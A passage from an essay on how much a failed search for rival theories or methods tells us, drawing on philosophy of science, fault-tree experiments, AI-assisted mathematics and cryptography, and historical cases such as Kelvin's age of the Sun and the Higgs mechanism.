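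Proof that something similar is possible doesn't prove that the job itself is possible. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing about how to prioritise problems when we have little idea of our chances, asks how hard it is to build an economically efficient fusion reactor. The sun shows that fusion releases energy, but it holds its fuel together with the gravity of an object about 330,000 times as massive as the Earth, so it doesn't show that a power station can do the same at a price people will pay. If engineers had only one reactor design and a long search had produced no other, that would still be bad news, even though fusion works in the sun.

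### Methods that nobody has thought of

A failed search can also mislead us because the searchers never thought of the right kind of thing. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of the theories that later replaced their own, even though the evidence available at the time supported the later theories equally well. Rowbottom (2019), in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, applies this idea to observations, models, predictions, explanations, methods, instruments, experiments and values. Like Stanford, he argues against scientific realism, the view that our well-confirmed theories are approximately true.

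Rowbottom uses a point about methods to draw a conclusion about theories. How well the evidence supports a theory depends on which experiments scientists have done, and they can only do experiments that someone has thought of. Henry Cavendish measured the density of the Earth in 1798, long after Newton's death, with a torsion balance, which detects tiny forces by the twisting of a wire. In 1960 the physicist Leonard Schiff proposed testing general relativity with a gyroscope in orbit, and Gravity Probe B, the satellite that carried out the test, launched more than forty years later. Blind trials, in which participants don't know which treatment they are getting, were possible for centuries before the first known one. Commissioners appointed by Louis XVI ran it in the late eighteenth century to investigate claims about "animal magnetism".

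The blind trial is the most useful of these examples for judging methods in general, because it needed no new technology. Evidently, a simple and valuable method can go unnoticed for a very long time. But the blind trial is a weaker example of a failed search, since Rowbottom doesn't show that many people were looking for such a method and missed it.

Experiments that nobody has thought of yet can also change how many rivals a theory is found to have. Dawid and colleagues count the Copenhagen and de Broglie–Bohm versions of quantum mechanics as one theory. Rowbottom asks why we should think that no experiment could ever tell them apart, given that predictions depend on background assumptions that may change. If somebody devised such an experiment, a theory that seemed to have no rival would turn out to have had one for decades.

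Values matter because they determine what counts as a better option. Thomas Kuhn's standard list of values for theories includes accuracy, scope and simplicity. Rowbottom argues that even if the list is complete, people may come to understand the items on it differently. For example, astronomers could reasonably disagree about which of two geometrical devices made a model of the planets more elegant. This affects methods at least as much. A treatment that has no rival when doctors care only about survival may have several once they also care about how patients feel.

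Our ignorance can also make us underrate the option we have. Rowbottom points out that for more than a hundred years after Newton, nobody knew how much classical mechanics could predict, because physicists had not yet developed the necessary models and reformulations. Similarly, a method that seems likely to fail may succeed once someone finds a better way to apply it. British scientists in the eighteenth century made the opposite mistake about the tides. Newton's theory explained so much about them that these scientists saw little point in studying them further, although much remained to be discovered.

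Rowbottom repeats the argument in a 2019 book, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews under the title *The Instrument of Science*. The reviewer, who also opposes realism, welcomes the extension but objects that it supports opposition to realism in general rather than Rowbottom's specific view that science is valuable mainly for what it lets us understand about and do with observable things. Virmajoki is less impressed by the length of Rowbottom's list, arguing that everyone already accepts that science will change in ways nobody can now foresee, so finding unconceived items at many levels doesn't automatically have new consequences. What matters is how fundamental the changes could be. Virmajoki does agree that a gap at one level can spread to others. For example, scientists who lack a model can miss a prediction that would have changed their choice of theory.

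Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, object to Stanford's original argument in a way that also helps with methods. They distinguish alternatives that scientists at the time could have conceived, but didn't, from alternatives that they couldn't have conceived given what they knew. On their account, nobody in Newton's day could have conceived of special relativity, which needed nineteenth-century mathematics and experiments on the speed of light in moving water, so it would be odd to call not conceiving of it a failure of imagination.

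Blind trials seem to be an alternative that people could have conceived of. But nobody in Cavendish's time could have conceived of measuring the strength of gravity with clouds of very cold atoms, as physicists did in 2014, so their failure to find that method could not have been evidence against it. Such possibilities hardly matter to someone who needs a working method this year, because a method that nobody can yet conceive of won't be ready in time, but they matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to give up on the problem.

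## How much does a failed search tell us?

People can be very good at comparing the options they know without knowing any good ones. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used this point against inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever theory explains the evidence best. He argued that we can only compare theories that somebody has proposed, so "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot", meaning a set that contains no correct theory. To believe the theory we select, we must already think that the correct theory was probably in the set, and the comparison gives us no reason to think so.

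Van Fraassen and three co-authors later defended the objection in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997). They point out that it would hold even if the best explanation of the evidence were always true, because we choose among the explanations we have come up with, and the best one may not be among them.

Suppose we know two theories, A and B, and give A a probability of 40% and B 20%. The other 40% goes to the catch-all, the hypothesis that the right theory is not on our list. We then see an experimental result that was 50% likely if A is right and 10% likely if B is right. By Bayes' rule, the odds of A against B rise from 2:1 to 10:1, whatever the catch-all's probability. But to say how probable A is, we also need to know how likely the result was if the catch-all is right. If that likelihood is 5%, A now has a probability of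 83%. If it is 50%, A has a probability of only 48%. Nobody can calculate the likelihood, because the catch-all makes no predictions.

### Can people rank theories well without having a true one?

In *Is the Best Good Enough?*, Peter Lipton (1993) says that, on van Fraassen's view, trusting the best available theory is like betting that Jones will win the Olympics when all one knows is that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain. Lipton thinks this objection fails. According to the objection, scientists can reliably rank the theories they have, but they have no reason to think their way of producing theories tends to produce true ones. Lipton argues that they couldn't rank theories reliably without having such a reason.

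He argues that scientists rank new theories with the help of theories they already accept. They use the accepted theories to understand how their instruments work, interpret the data and judge what is plausible to begin with. If most of the accepted theories were badly wrong, the rankings would often be wrong too. But the accepted theories came first in earlier rankings of the same kind. So if scientists rank theories reliably, many of the theories that came first must have been roughly true, and scientists must therefore be fairly good at thinking of true theories.

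Lipton also answers a critic who says that scientists are only moderately reliable. He imagines two isolated scientific communities that have always been equally good at ranking theories. One happened to think of true theories in the past, and the other thought only of wildly wrong ones. The second community would now be worse at judging new theories, however careful it was, because it would compare them with false beliefs. Even moderate reliability therefore requires beliefs near the truth.

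This is a good argument against the view that all of science might be a bad lot. It helps much less with any single theory, and Lipton accepts that scientists sometimes fail to think of anything even approximately correct. It also works best when the accepted theories came from the same people and habits as the new ones. In a young field, the accepted theories may have come from elsewhere. Psychologists could use sound statistics and well-understood brain scanners to rank ten theories of dreaming correctly even if all ten were wrong.

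The reply is even weaker for methods. A clinical trial can reliably rank ten treatments for a disease when none of them cures it, because running the trial requires true beliefs about measurement and chance but not knowledge of what a cure would be. Lipton himself says that a ranking isn't enough for practical decisions. Before giving someone a drug with serious side effects, a doctor needs to know how likely it is to work, not just whether it is more likely to work than the other drugs.

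Lipton has another reply, which suits methods better. A theory and its denial can't both be false, so a scientist who compares the two must have the truth among the options. For example, either all planets move in ellipses or some don't. With a drug, we can compare "it works" with "it doesn't" by giving half the patients a placebo, and the number of other drugs nobody has thought of doesn't matter. This is harder with a broad theory, because its denial includes the catch-all, so the scientist again has to guess how likely the evidence would be if some unknown theory were true.

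Philosophers still disagree about the bad lot objection. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, finds Lipton's reply unconvincing but thinks that van Fraassen's argument also fails, because our justification for believing an explanation doesn't come from comparing it with others. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, concludes that the most influential replies that treat the objection as a plain mistake do not refute it.

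The more practical proposals change the rule of inference instead. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would let people infer the best explanation only once they have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which tends to happen late in an inquiry. Dellsén, in *Explanatory Consolidation*, asks how the best available explanation becomes good enough to believe, and treats failed attempts to find a better one as part of that process. On either view, people need to be able to tell whether they have searched properly.

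### How well people notice what is missing

The best-known evidence on this comes from an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes it again with the main figures. The researchers showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that won't start. It had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

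Some students saw a version with three of the six branches missing. The researchers told everyone that the categories shown probably didn't cover all possibilities. If the students had noticed the missing branches, they would have moved their share to "all other problems". The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Cause | Students, full tree | Students, shorter tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, shorter tree |
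|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown | 11% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14% | not shown | 25% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5% | not shown | 3% | not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 6% | 22% |
| Correct figure for "all other" | | 47% | | 44% |

The students who saw the shorter tree should have put 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14%. They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. Another group, who saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, put 23% where they should have put 61%.

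Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems slightly harsh. The mechanics attributed 38% of failures to the missing branches, and their figure for "all other problems" was about 16 points higher with the shorter tree, so they allowed for roughly two-fifths of what was missing. Students with the same tree allowed for about a sixth. The difference may be partly chance, because there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other. Even the mechanics' figure for "all other problems" was only about half what it should have been.

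In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. An incomplete list of dangers, such as a list of the ways AI could cause harm, can therefore make the whole problem look smaller.

The people in these studies judged a list that someone else had written. Tom Mehle (1982) instead asked expert and novice mechanics to think of their own explanations for a car's symptoms. Both groups left out many plausible causes, and both were too confident that their lists were complete. Charles Gettys and colleagues (1987) found a similar problem when they asked people to suggest solutions to a university's parking shortage. Individuals missed many of the good options that other participants had thought of.

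Later researchers have questioned what the fault tree experiment measures. Edward Hirt and John Castellan (1988) argued that people redefine the remaining categories when a branch is missing. Without a "starting system" branch, for example, someone who thinks of a corroded cable might file it under "battery" instead of forgetting it. The instructions could also have misled people, since they described the displayed branches as "major" causes and people could reasonably infer that anything left out was minor, though an experienced mechanic should know that it wasn't.

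Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three explanations: that missing causes don't come to mind, that people are unsure which category a cause belongs to, and that people trust whoever drew the diagram. They concluded that the failure of causes to come to mind broadly threatens estimates of this kind, and that unclear categories make the problem worse. So people do overlook causes, but the original figures probably exaggerate how much.

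Engineers can sometimes estimate the catch-all without thinking of what is in it. Slovic and colleagues mention that about one dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled. That figure covers every cause of failure, including those that no engineer had listed. If the causes on an engineer's list add up to a risk of 1 in 1,000, the remaining 7 in 3,000 is a sensible first estimate for everything else. But this method needs a long record of similar cases, and people worry most about unlisted causes when the technology is new and has no such record.

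### Why a whole field can miss the same thing

A large community of researchers doesn't make up for blind spots that all its members share. Suppose a rival method exists and each of 100 researchers has a 5% chance of finding it. If their chances are independent, there is only a 0.6% chance that they all miss it. But if there is also an even chance that finding the rival takes an idea none of them ever learned, the chance that they all miss it rises to just over 50%. Another thousand researchers with the same education would hardly lower it.

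Researchers in one field usually have much the same education, learn the default from the same textbooks, and apply to the same funders. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a medical school and found that reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to areas of the life sciences after a leading researcher died young. That person's collaborators published less in the area, and outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Some people seem to have had ideas worth pursuing but stayed out of the area while its leader was alive.

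Tools can also narrow a search. In a 2020 essay of that name, the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the phrase "the hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the important pieces by the end of the 1980s, but the networks ran badly on ordinary processors, and most of the field worked on other approaches. Neural networks began to succeed when researchers ran them on graphics chips designed for video games. Hooker describes a 2012 project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images. A year later, another team did the same task with two processors and four graphics chips.

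In 2000, the lack of impressive results from large neural networks was poor evidence against them, because nobody had the equipment to test them fairly. Methods that don't suit current hardware can also go without a fair test. In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Fraser Mince, Hooker and colleagues tested how well popular machine-learning software runs on types of chip other than the one its developers mainly use. They found that the software could lose more than 40% of its key functions, and that some of those that still worked became far too slow. A researcher whose idea needs an unusual chip may therefore give up on it for reasons unrelated to its merit.

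A hardware lottery makes the failure of an untested approach less informative, so it should move our confidence in the default back towards where it was before anyone searched. Our confidence shouldn't fall below that level, because a hardware lottery isn't evidence that a better idea exists.

### When a stronger searcher arrives

We can find out how much earlier searches missed by having a much more capable searcher search the same area again. AI did this for mathematics in 2026, and the results are unusually clear because a computer can check a finished proof.

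In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems whose main results nobody had improved on for at least a decade. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), the computer scientist Henry Yuen writes that he spent a couple of years as a graduate student working in the area of one of these problems. On October 6, the company released 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

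Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing on the company's professional service, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. For comparison, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a man who had spent thousands of hours over 24 years on one of the problems, Barnette's conjecture in graph theory.

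In 78 of the 372 cases, the model found a counterexample to a general claim. People often believe such a claim partly because nobody has found a counterexample, and in those 78 cases that reason was misleading.

Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals shows that a field can search hard but narrowly. The problem asks whether an algorithm could take any equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by adding and multiplying, and tell whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues explain that the problem stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions using a certain simple type of formula. The model's proof that no such algorithm exists does not need that definition. The earlier failures were therefore good evidence that one approach was difficult, but much weaker evidence about the problem itself.

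The roughly 3,600 problems on which the model reported nothing are harder to interpret. The model fully solved about 234 of the 4,000 problems, or 6%. If half of the 4,000 were within reach of present-day mathematics, the model found only about 12% of the solutions it could have found, and its failure on a given problem lowers the chance that the problem is within reach from 50% to 47%. If only a tenth were within reach, it found nearly 60% of the available solutions, and a failure lowers the chance from 10% to about 4%. The number of successes is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine how much weight to give the failures.

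We can't do even this much without knowing how many problems the model attempted. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August and put the cost of each at under $2,000, Willison pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

Mathematics is also a favourable case because people can generate thousands of candidate proofs and use software to reject the bad ones. No software can do that for theories of how a new technology might cause harm, so a stronger searcher in such a field may produce more candidates than anyone has time to assess.

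### Ciphers that nobody has broken

Cryptographers rely on failed searches more openly than almost anyone else. They have no proof that the ciphers in everyday use are secure, so they publish a design, invite others to attack it, and trust it more the longer it survives.

Relying on a failed search has sometimes led to the wrong conclusion. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for a new US encryption standard, in about an hour on a single processor core. The approach behind SIKE had been public since 2011, and specialists had studied it closely. The attack relied on a theorem about elliptic curves that had been in print since 1997, in a part of the subject that few cryptographers read.

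AI models are now used in the search. In the summer of 2026, Willison notes, Anthropic spent $100,000 using its model Claude Mythos Preview to find cryptographic weaknesses. On November 30, the company published four papers presenting an internal model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One describes a new attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of specialists, found that the attack doesn't break the current US standards but expects the attack to improve.

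The three supportive papers contain proofs, so their value doesn't depend on how hard anyone looked for an attack. The attack is a reason to worry about related systems, but it also makes the model's future failed searches more informative, because we now know it can find attacks of this type. If a similar model spends months on the US standards and finds nothing, that will be better evidence of their security than the same result from a model that had never found an attack on anything.

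On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. They had told the US government first, and they didn't name the algorithms or disclose their methods. This was probably responsible, but it means that for some time before the announcement, an independent expert could have said in good faith that nobody knew of such a weakness, and been wrong. In cryptography, people who find a rival or a flaw often have good reasons to keep quiet, so public silence is weaker evidence than in astronomy.

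### What makes a failed search informative

As with a drug test, the sensitivity of a search matters most, and one can measure it by planting answers. Before concluding that reviewers have found every serious flaw in a design, an engineer can add ten flaws on purpose and count how many the reviewers report. Suppose there was an even chance that the design had a further serious flaw, and the reviewers didn't find one. If they caught eight of the planted flaws, that chance falls to about 17%. If they caught only one, it falls to about 47%. For a model that looks for proofs, the planted problems could be ones that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. People can only plant what they have thought of, so this test probably overestimates how well the search would find something unfamiliar.

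Running several different searches also helps. Suppose two reviewers separately check the same design. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first one found, so a reasonable guess is that those 15 are half of all the flaws, which makes 30 in total. Together the reviewers found 25, so about five are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. If the reviewers had the same training, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low. Two reviewers from different fields are therefore more useful than two from the same field, even if each finds fewer flaws.

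The searchers' incentives also matter. A cryptographer who breaks a famous cipher becomes famous, so many clever people try, and most of those who succeed publish. A team about to release a product has little to gain from discovering a better alternative to its safety plan. If the team pays outsiders for every serious problem they find, and they find none, their failure is stronger evidence than the team's own.

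Someone also has to record how many attempts the searchers made, how varied their ideas were, what standard a rival had to meet, and which candidates they rejected and why. Without this record, nobody can distinguish a thorough search from an afternoon's discussion, or tell whether the searchers found rivals and ruled them out by definition. The record should also include the date and the tools used, because a model may now be able to repeat in three hours a search that was as thorough as possible in 2024.

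## What became of earlier defaults that had no known rival?

We can also judge a failed search for rivals by what turns up later, and some defaults are old enough for this. For each one, we can ask what its defenders claimed, how broadly they described their idea, who had looked for rivals and how hard, and what happened to the idea.

### The heat of the Sun

In an 1862 magazine article on the age of the Sun's heat, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, concluded that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for as long as 100 million years, and almost certainly not for 500 million. The accepted age of the Earth is now 4.5 billion years (Newcomb 2019, *Kelvin, Wenner, and the Ages of the Sun and the Earth*).

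Kelvin believed that the heat came from gravity. Small bodies had fallen together to form the Sun, and their collisions had heated it. He called some version of this theory certainly true and gave three reasons:

1. "No other natural explanation, except by chemical action, can be conceived."
2. Chemical reactions in a body as heavy as the Sun would produce only about 3,000 years' worth of heat.
3. Gravity could easily have produced 20 million years' worth.

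The second and third reasons are calculations that were roughly right. The mistake was in the first, which is the strongest form of the argument from no alternatives because it rules out every conceivable alternative.

Kelvin ended the article by warning that the Sun would grow too weak to support people within some millions of years, unless there were "sources now unknown to us". He attached this caveat only to his forecast and not to his estimate of the Sun's age, although an unknown source of heat would matter just as much for the past.

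The search behind his first reason was brief but competent. James's *Thermodynamics and Sources of Solar Heat, 1846-1862* describes how Julius Robert Mayer, a German physician who helped discover the conservation of energy, worked through the possible sources of the Sun's heat in the 1840s. Mayer rejected burning, the slow cooling of a hot body, the Sun's rotation and an old comparison of the Sun to a ringing bell, and settled on falling meteors. Kelvin reached a similar answer in 1854 without having read Mayer. Physicists had already measured how much heat the Sun gives out, so they could test each candidate with arithmetic.

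Other people joined the search later. Kragh (2016) finds in *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910* that most of the opposition came from amateurs and from people outside physics and astronomy. The industrialist William Siemens, for example, suggested that the Sun burns thin gas drawn in from space, and that sunlight splits the burnt products so that they can burn again. This would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Almost all the proposals relied on kinds of energy that physicists already knew about.

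An earlier, more specific version of Kelvin's theory had also failed. In 1854 he thought that meteors were still falling into the Sun and heating it, but this required more matter close to the Sun than astronomers could find. By 1862 he thought that most of the meteors had fallen in the distant past, and he had partly adopted the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz's view that the Sun releases heat as it shrinks. He remained sure that gravity was the source of the heat. MacTutor's *Kelvin on the sun* reproduces a later lecture in which he said that Helmholtz's version was as probable as any assumption about prehistoric times could be.

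In 1877 James Croll, a self-taught Scottish geologist, objected in *On the Probable Origin and Age of the Sun* that physicists who attributed the Sun's heat to gravity were assuming that "because no other source can be conceived of, there is no other source". He calculated from the mud in the Mississippi that rain and rivers lower the land by about one foot in 6,000 years. Even at twice that rate, erosion would have needed 45 million years to remove the three miles of rock that he estimated had worn away since the Old Red Sandstone period. He assumed that as much time had passed before that period, which made the oldest layered rocks at least 90 million years old. Gravity could supply only about 20 million years of heat, so Croll concluded that the Sun must have had another source.

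Croll's own candidate was a collision between two dark bodies moving at hundreds of miles per second, which nobody had any independent reason to believe in. Twelve years later, apparently forgetting his own objection, he wrote in *Stellar Evolution and Its Relations to Geological Time* that there were "two, and only two, conceivable sources" of the Sun's energy.

The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin made a better attempt in 1899. He asked whether atoms might contain enormous energies that the extreme conditions at the centre of the Sun could release. He also pointed out that scientists had once been satisfied with the chemical theory and then with the meteoric theory, and that both had proved inadequate. This is the meta-inductive argument used against the default. When a field's previous two answers to a question have failed, the lack of a known alternative is a poor reason to trust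 the current one.

By then many scientists had stopped believing in the contraction theory, but *Reluctant Pioneer of Nuclear Astrophysics* (Kragh, 2021) reports that most of them kept it because they could find nothing better. The first serious replacement, heat from radium, was also wrong. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde discovered how much heat radium gives off, and Ernest Rutherford calculated that 2.5 parts per million of radium could power the Sun. Nobody found convincing signs of radium in sunlight, and scientists had dropped the idea by about 1915. In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington called the contraction theory "an unburied corpse" and suggested that the Sun turns hydrogen into helium, though for much of the 1920s he leaned towards the incorrect idea that protons and electrons annihilate each other. Hans Bethe essentially solved the problem in 1939 with a detailed theory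 of nuclear fusion.

No search in 1862 could have identified nuclear fusion as the source of the Sun's heat, because physicists didn't discover the atomic nucleus until 1911. Kelvin and Mayer would have found no alternative to gravity whether or not one existed, so their failure to find one was almost no evidence that gravity was the only source. Kelvin could still have known how little anyone understood about the inside of an atom or the centre of the Sun. He also knew that geologists needed far more time than his theory allowed, but he treated this as a problem for the geologists.

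### Intelligence as symbol manipulation

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, defended the "physical symbol system hypothesis" in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the published version of their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They appealed openly to its lack of rivals.

A physical symbol system is a machine that stores patterns called symbols, combines them into expressions, and can create, change and delete those expressions. An expression can stand for an object or for a process that the machine can carry out. Newell and Simon claimed that people can organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence, and that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system.

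Newell and Simon's main evidence was programs that played chess or solved puzzles, which suggested that symbols were sufficient for intelligence, and computer models of human problem solving, which suggested that symbols were necessary. They added what they called negative evidence, "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how a person or a machine could act intelligently.

To support this, Newell and Simon looked at theories in psychology ranging from behaviourism to Gestalt theory, which explains perception and thought in terms of organised wholes, and found no real competitor. Neither school had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks or stated its theory as precisely as a computer program. They added that both schools were vague enough for one to reinterpret their theories as information processing and absorb them into the symbol hypothesis.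 Fodor treated other psychologists' vocabularies in much the same way in a book published the same year as the lecture.

This comparison left out neural networks. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had published a mathematical model of them in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt had introduced the perceptron, a version that could learn, in the late 1950s. Newell and Simon knew of McCulloch, since earlier in the lecture they adapted the title of one of his papers to frame their question about symbols.

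Neural networks would have met one of the two standards, because a network can be described as precisely as any program. They would have failed the other, because in 1975 nobody could get a network to do anything very complex, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 that the simplest networks cannot learn some very easy distinctions. But nobody had shown that symbol systems could produce general intelligence either, so the default hadn't met the standard that its rivals had to meet.

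Neural networks overtook other methods of image recognition in 2012, once researchers had suitable hardware. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, and nobody programmed them with explicit symbols for the things they reason about. Researchers have therefore built more capable machines with neural networks than by following the hypothesis.

It is harder to say whether the claim of necessity was false. A defender could point out that language models read and write words, which are symbols, or that researchers may yet find something like a symbol system inside the networks. But if defenders can make the hypothesis fit any machine that turns out to be intelligent, its lack of competitors is very weak evidence for it.

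### Speech recognition and translation

A default method can be replaced without having been wrong. From the 1980s until about 2010, nearly all speech recognisers used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a sequence of hidden states, each corresponding roughly to part of a speech sound. The software searches for the sequence of states most likely to have produced the recording. This requires a measure of how well each short slice of sound fits each state, and the standard way to calculate it was with a statistical model called a Gaussian mixture.

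The search for a better method was long and well funded. US government agencies organised shared tests that let laboratories compare their error rates on the same recordings, so anyone with a better method could prove it.

The method that eventually won had been tried around 1990, when Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan replaced the Gaussian mixture with a neural network and kept the rest of the system. The improvement was too small to persuade most laboratories to switch. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from four research groups explain that the computers and training methods of that time could not handle networks with many layers. Twenty years later, better computers and training methods had made such networks practical. After training on 309 hours of speech, the old method got 27.4% of the words wrong on a standard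 test of telephone conversations, while a deep network got 18.5% wrong. The old method needed about 2,000 hours of speech to reach 18.6%.

In *Towards Increasing Speech Recognition Error Rates* (1996), Bourlard, Morgan and Hynek Hermansky argued that a truly new idea usually does worse at first, because people have spent years tuning the old one. They also argued that a field which rewards only lower error rates will abandon new ideas too early. If they were right, the shared tests that made the search for alternatives look so thorough also narrowed it.

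Whether the default was replaced around 2012 depends on how broadly we describe it. Gaussian mixtures stopped being the default then, but hidden Markov models survived for several more years as the framework around the new networks, until systems that turn sound directly into text began to replace them too. The broadest idea, that a recogniser should learn from recordings instead of following rules written by linguists, is still the default.

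Machine translation changed faster. By 2016 the standard tool was the recurrent neural network, which processes a sentence one word at a time while keeping a running summary. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had improved it in 2014 by adding "attention", which lets the network draw on whichever words in the original matter most for the next word of the translation. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues kept the attention, removed the recurrence and called the result a transformer. On a standard English-to-German test, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with human translations, the transformer scored 28.4. The best recurrent system, which combined several networks, had scored 26.3. The transformer was also quicker to train, because it could process all the words of a sentence at once.

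Recurrent networks already had a known rival when the transformer was published. A month earlier, another team had published a translation system without recurrence that scored about as well as the best recurrent one. But someone listing possible rivals in 2016 could easily have missed the transformer, because its main ingredient, attention, was already part of the default, and the new idea was to remove the recurrence.

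Any belief that the older methods were the best possible turned out to be false, but neither change shows that people had been wrong to use them. Hidden Markov models, for example, produced working dictation software for years.

### The Higgs mechanism

The Higgs mechanism is the best-known default that held up. Physicists needed to explain why the W and Z particles, which carry the weak nuclear force, have mass, because writing the masses directly into the equations gave nonsensical predictions at high energies. Three groups published the mechanism in 1964. In July 2012 the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider announced a new particle about 133 times as heavy as a proton, and its properties have so far matched those of the predicted Higgs particle.

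Physicists had looked for alternatives for nearly fifty years and found some. In the late 1970s several of them developed "technicolor", in which smaller particles bound together by a new force replace the Higgs field. Most physicists would count this as a version of the general mechanism. In the early 2000s others proposed models with extra dimensions of space and no Higgs particle at all. Stephen Hawking bet $100 that nobody would find the particle. So when physicists said there was no alternative, they meant none that most of them considered as good.

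Physicists also had a stronger reason for confidence than a failed search for alternatives. In 1977 Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Hank Thacker calculated that without a Higgs particle or anything in its place, the equations would give probabilities above 100% for some collisions at energies the Large Hadron Collider could later explore. Something new therefore had to appear within the experiment's reach. Like the surveyors who knew that traders had crossed the mountains, physicists knew there was an answer to find, so having only one good candidate was much stronger evidence for it.

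The physicists of 2000 had a theory that had already predicted the W and Z particles correctly, and they were extending it to energies only somewhat higher than those they had studied, whereas Kelvin was reasoning about matter in conditions that nobody had studied. How broadly the default was described doesn't explain the different outcomes, because Kelvin also trusted a general idea more than any version of it.

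The lack of rivals did little to help physicists choose between versions. Many expected several Higgs particles, as theories of supersymmetry require, or a composite one. The Large Hadron Collider has so far found a single particle that appears to be elementary. This is the simplest version, and many theorists had considered it implausible.

### Stanford and the theories of heredity

Scientists often defend a theory about things they cannot observe by ruling out every other explanation they can think of, which invites the bad lot objection. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues from historical cases that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious rivals to their theories, and that present scientists are no better at thinking of them. He concludes that our own theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

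The argument is about scientists' ability to imagine alternatives. Today's theories are more successful than the old ones, but that doesn't answer the argument, because it doesn't show that today's scientists are better at imagining alternatives.

In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford counts a theory as a missed rival only if the evidence of the time already supported it well and it was serious enough for later scientists to adopt it. Kelvin's failure to think of fusion doesn't qualify, because nothing known in 1862 supported fusion in particular. Stanford's main examples are three nineteenth-century theories of heredity.

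In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed "pangenesis", the theory that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. It held that children resemble their parents because the parents' bodies make the particles from which the children grow. Stanford argues that Darwin never conceived that the resemblance might have a common cause, with parent and child both growing from the same line of hereditary material, which the parent passed on but did not make.

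Darwin's cousin Francis Galton tested pangenesis by transfusing blood between rabbits, and dropped the idea of circulating particles when the experiments failed to support it. In the 1870s he proposed that a fertilised egg contains many hereditary elements, a few of which develop into the cells of the body while the rest stay latent and can pass to the next generation. This was close to the rival that Darwin had missed. But according to Stanford, Galton missed another possibility, that a hereditary element could direct the body's growth without becoming part of it.

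August Weismann separated the reproductive cells from the rest of the body more sharply than Galton had, but he assumed that as an embryo's cells specialise, each keeps only the hereditary material it needs. Biologists now know that almost every cell keeps a full copy and uses part of it.

These are good examples because each rival seems simple in hindsight and required no new instruments to imagine. But in the first case, Galton thought of something like the rival Darwin had missed within only a few years, after an experiment gave him a reason to look. He still allowed for the inheritance of some acquired traits, and Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton* suggests that he did so out of deference to Darwin. If so, what looks like a failure of imagination was partly reluctance to contradict a famous relative.

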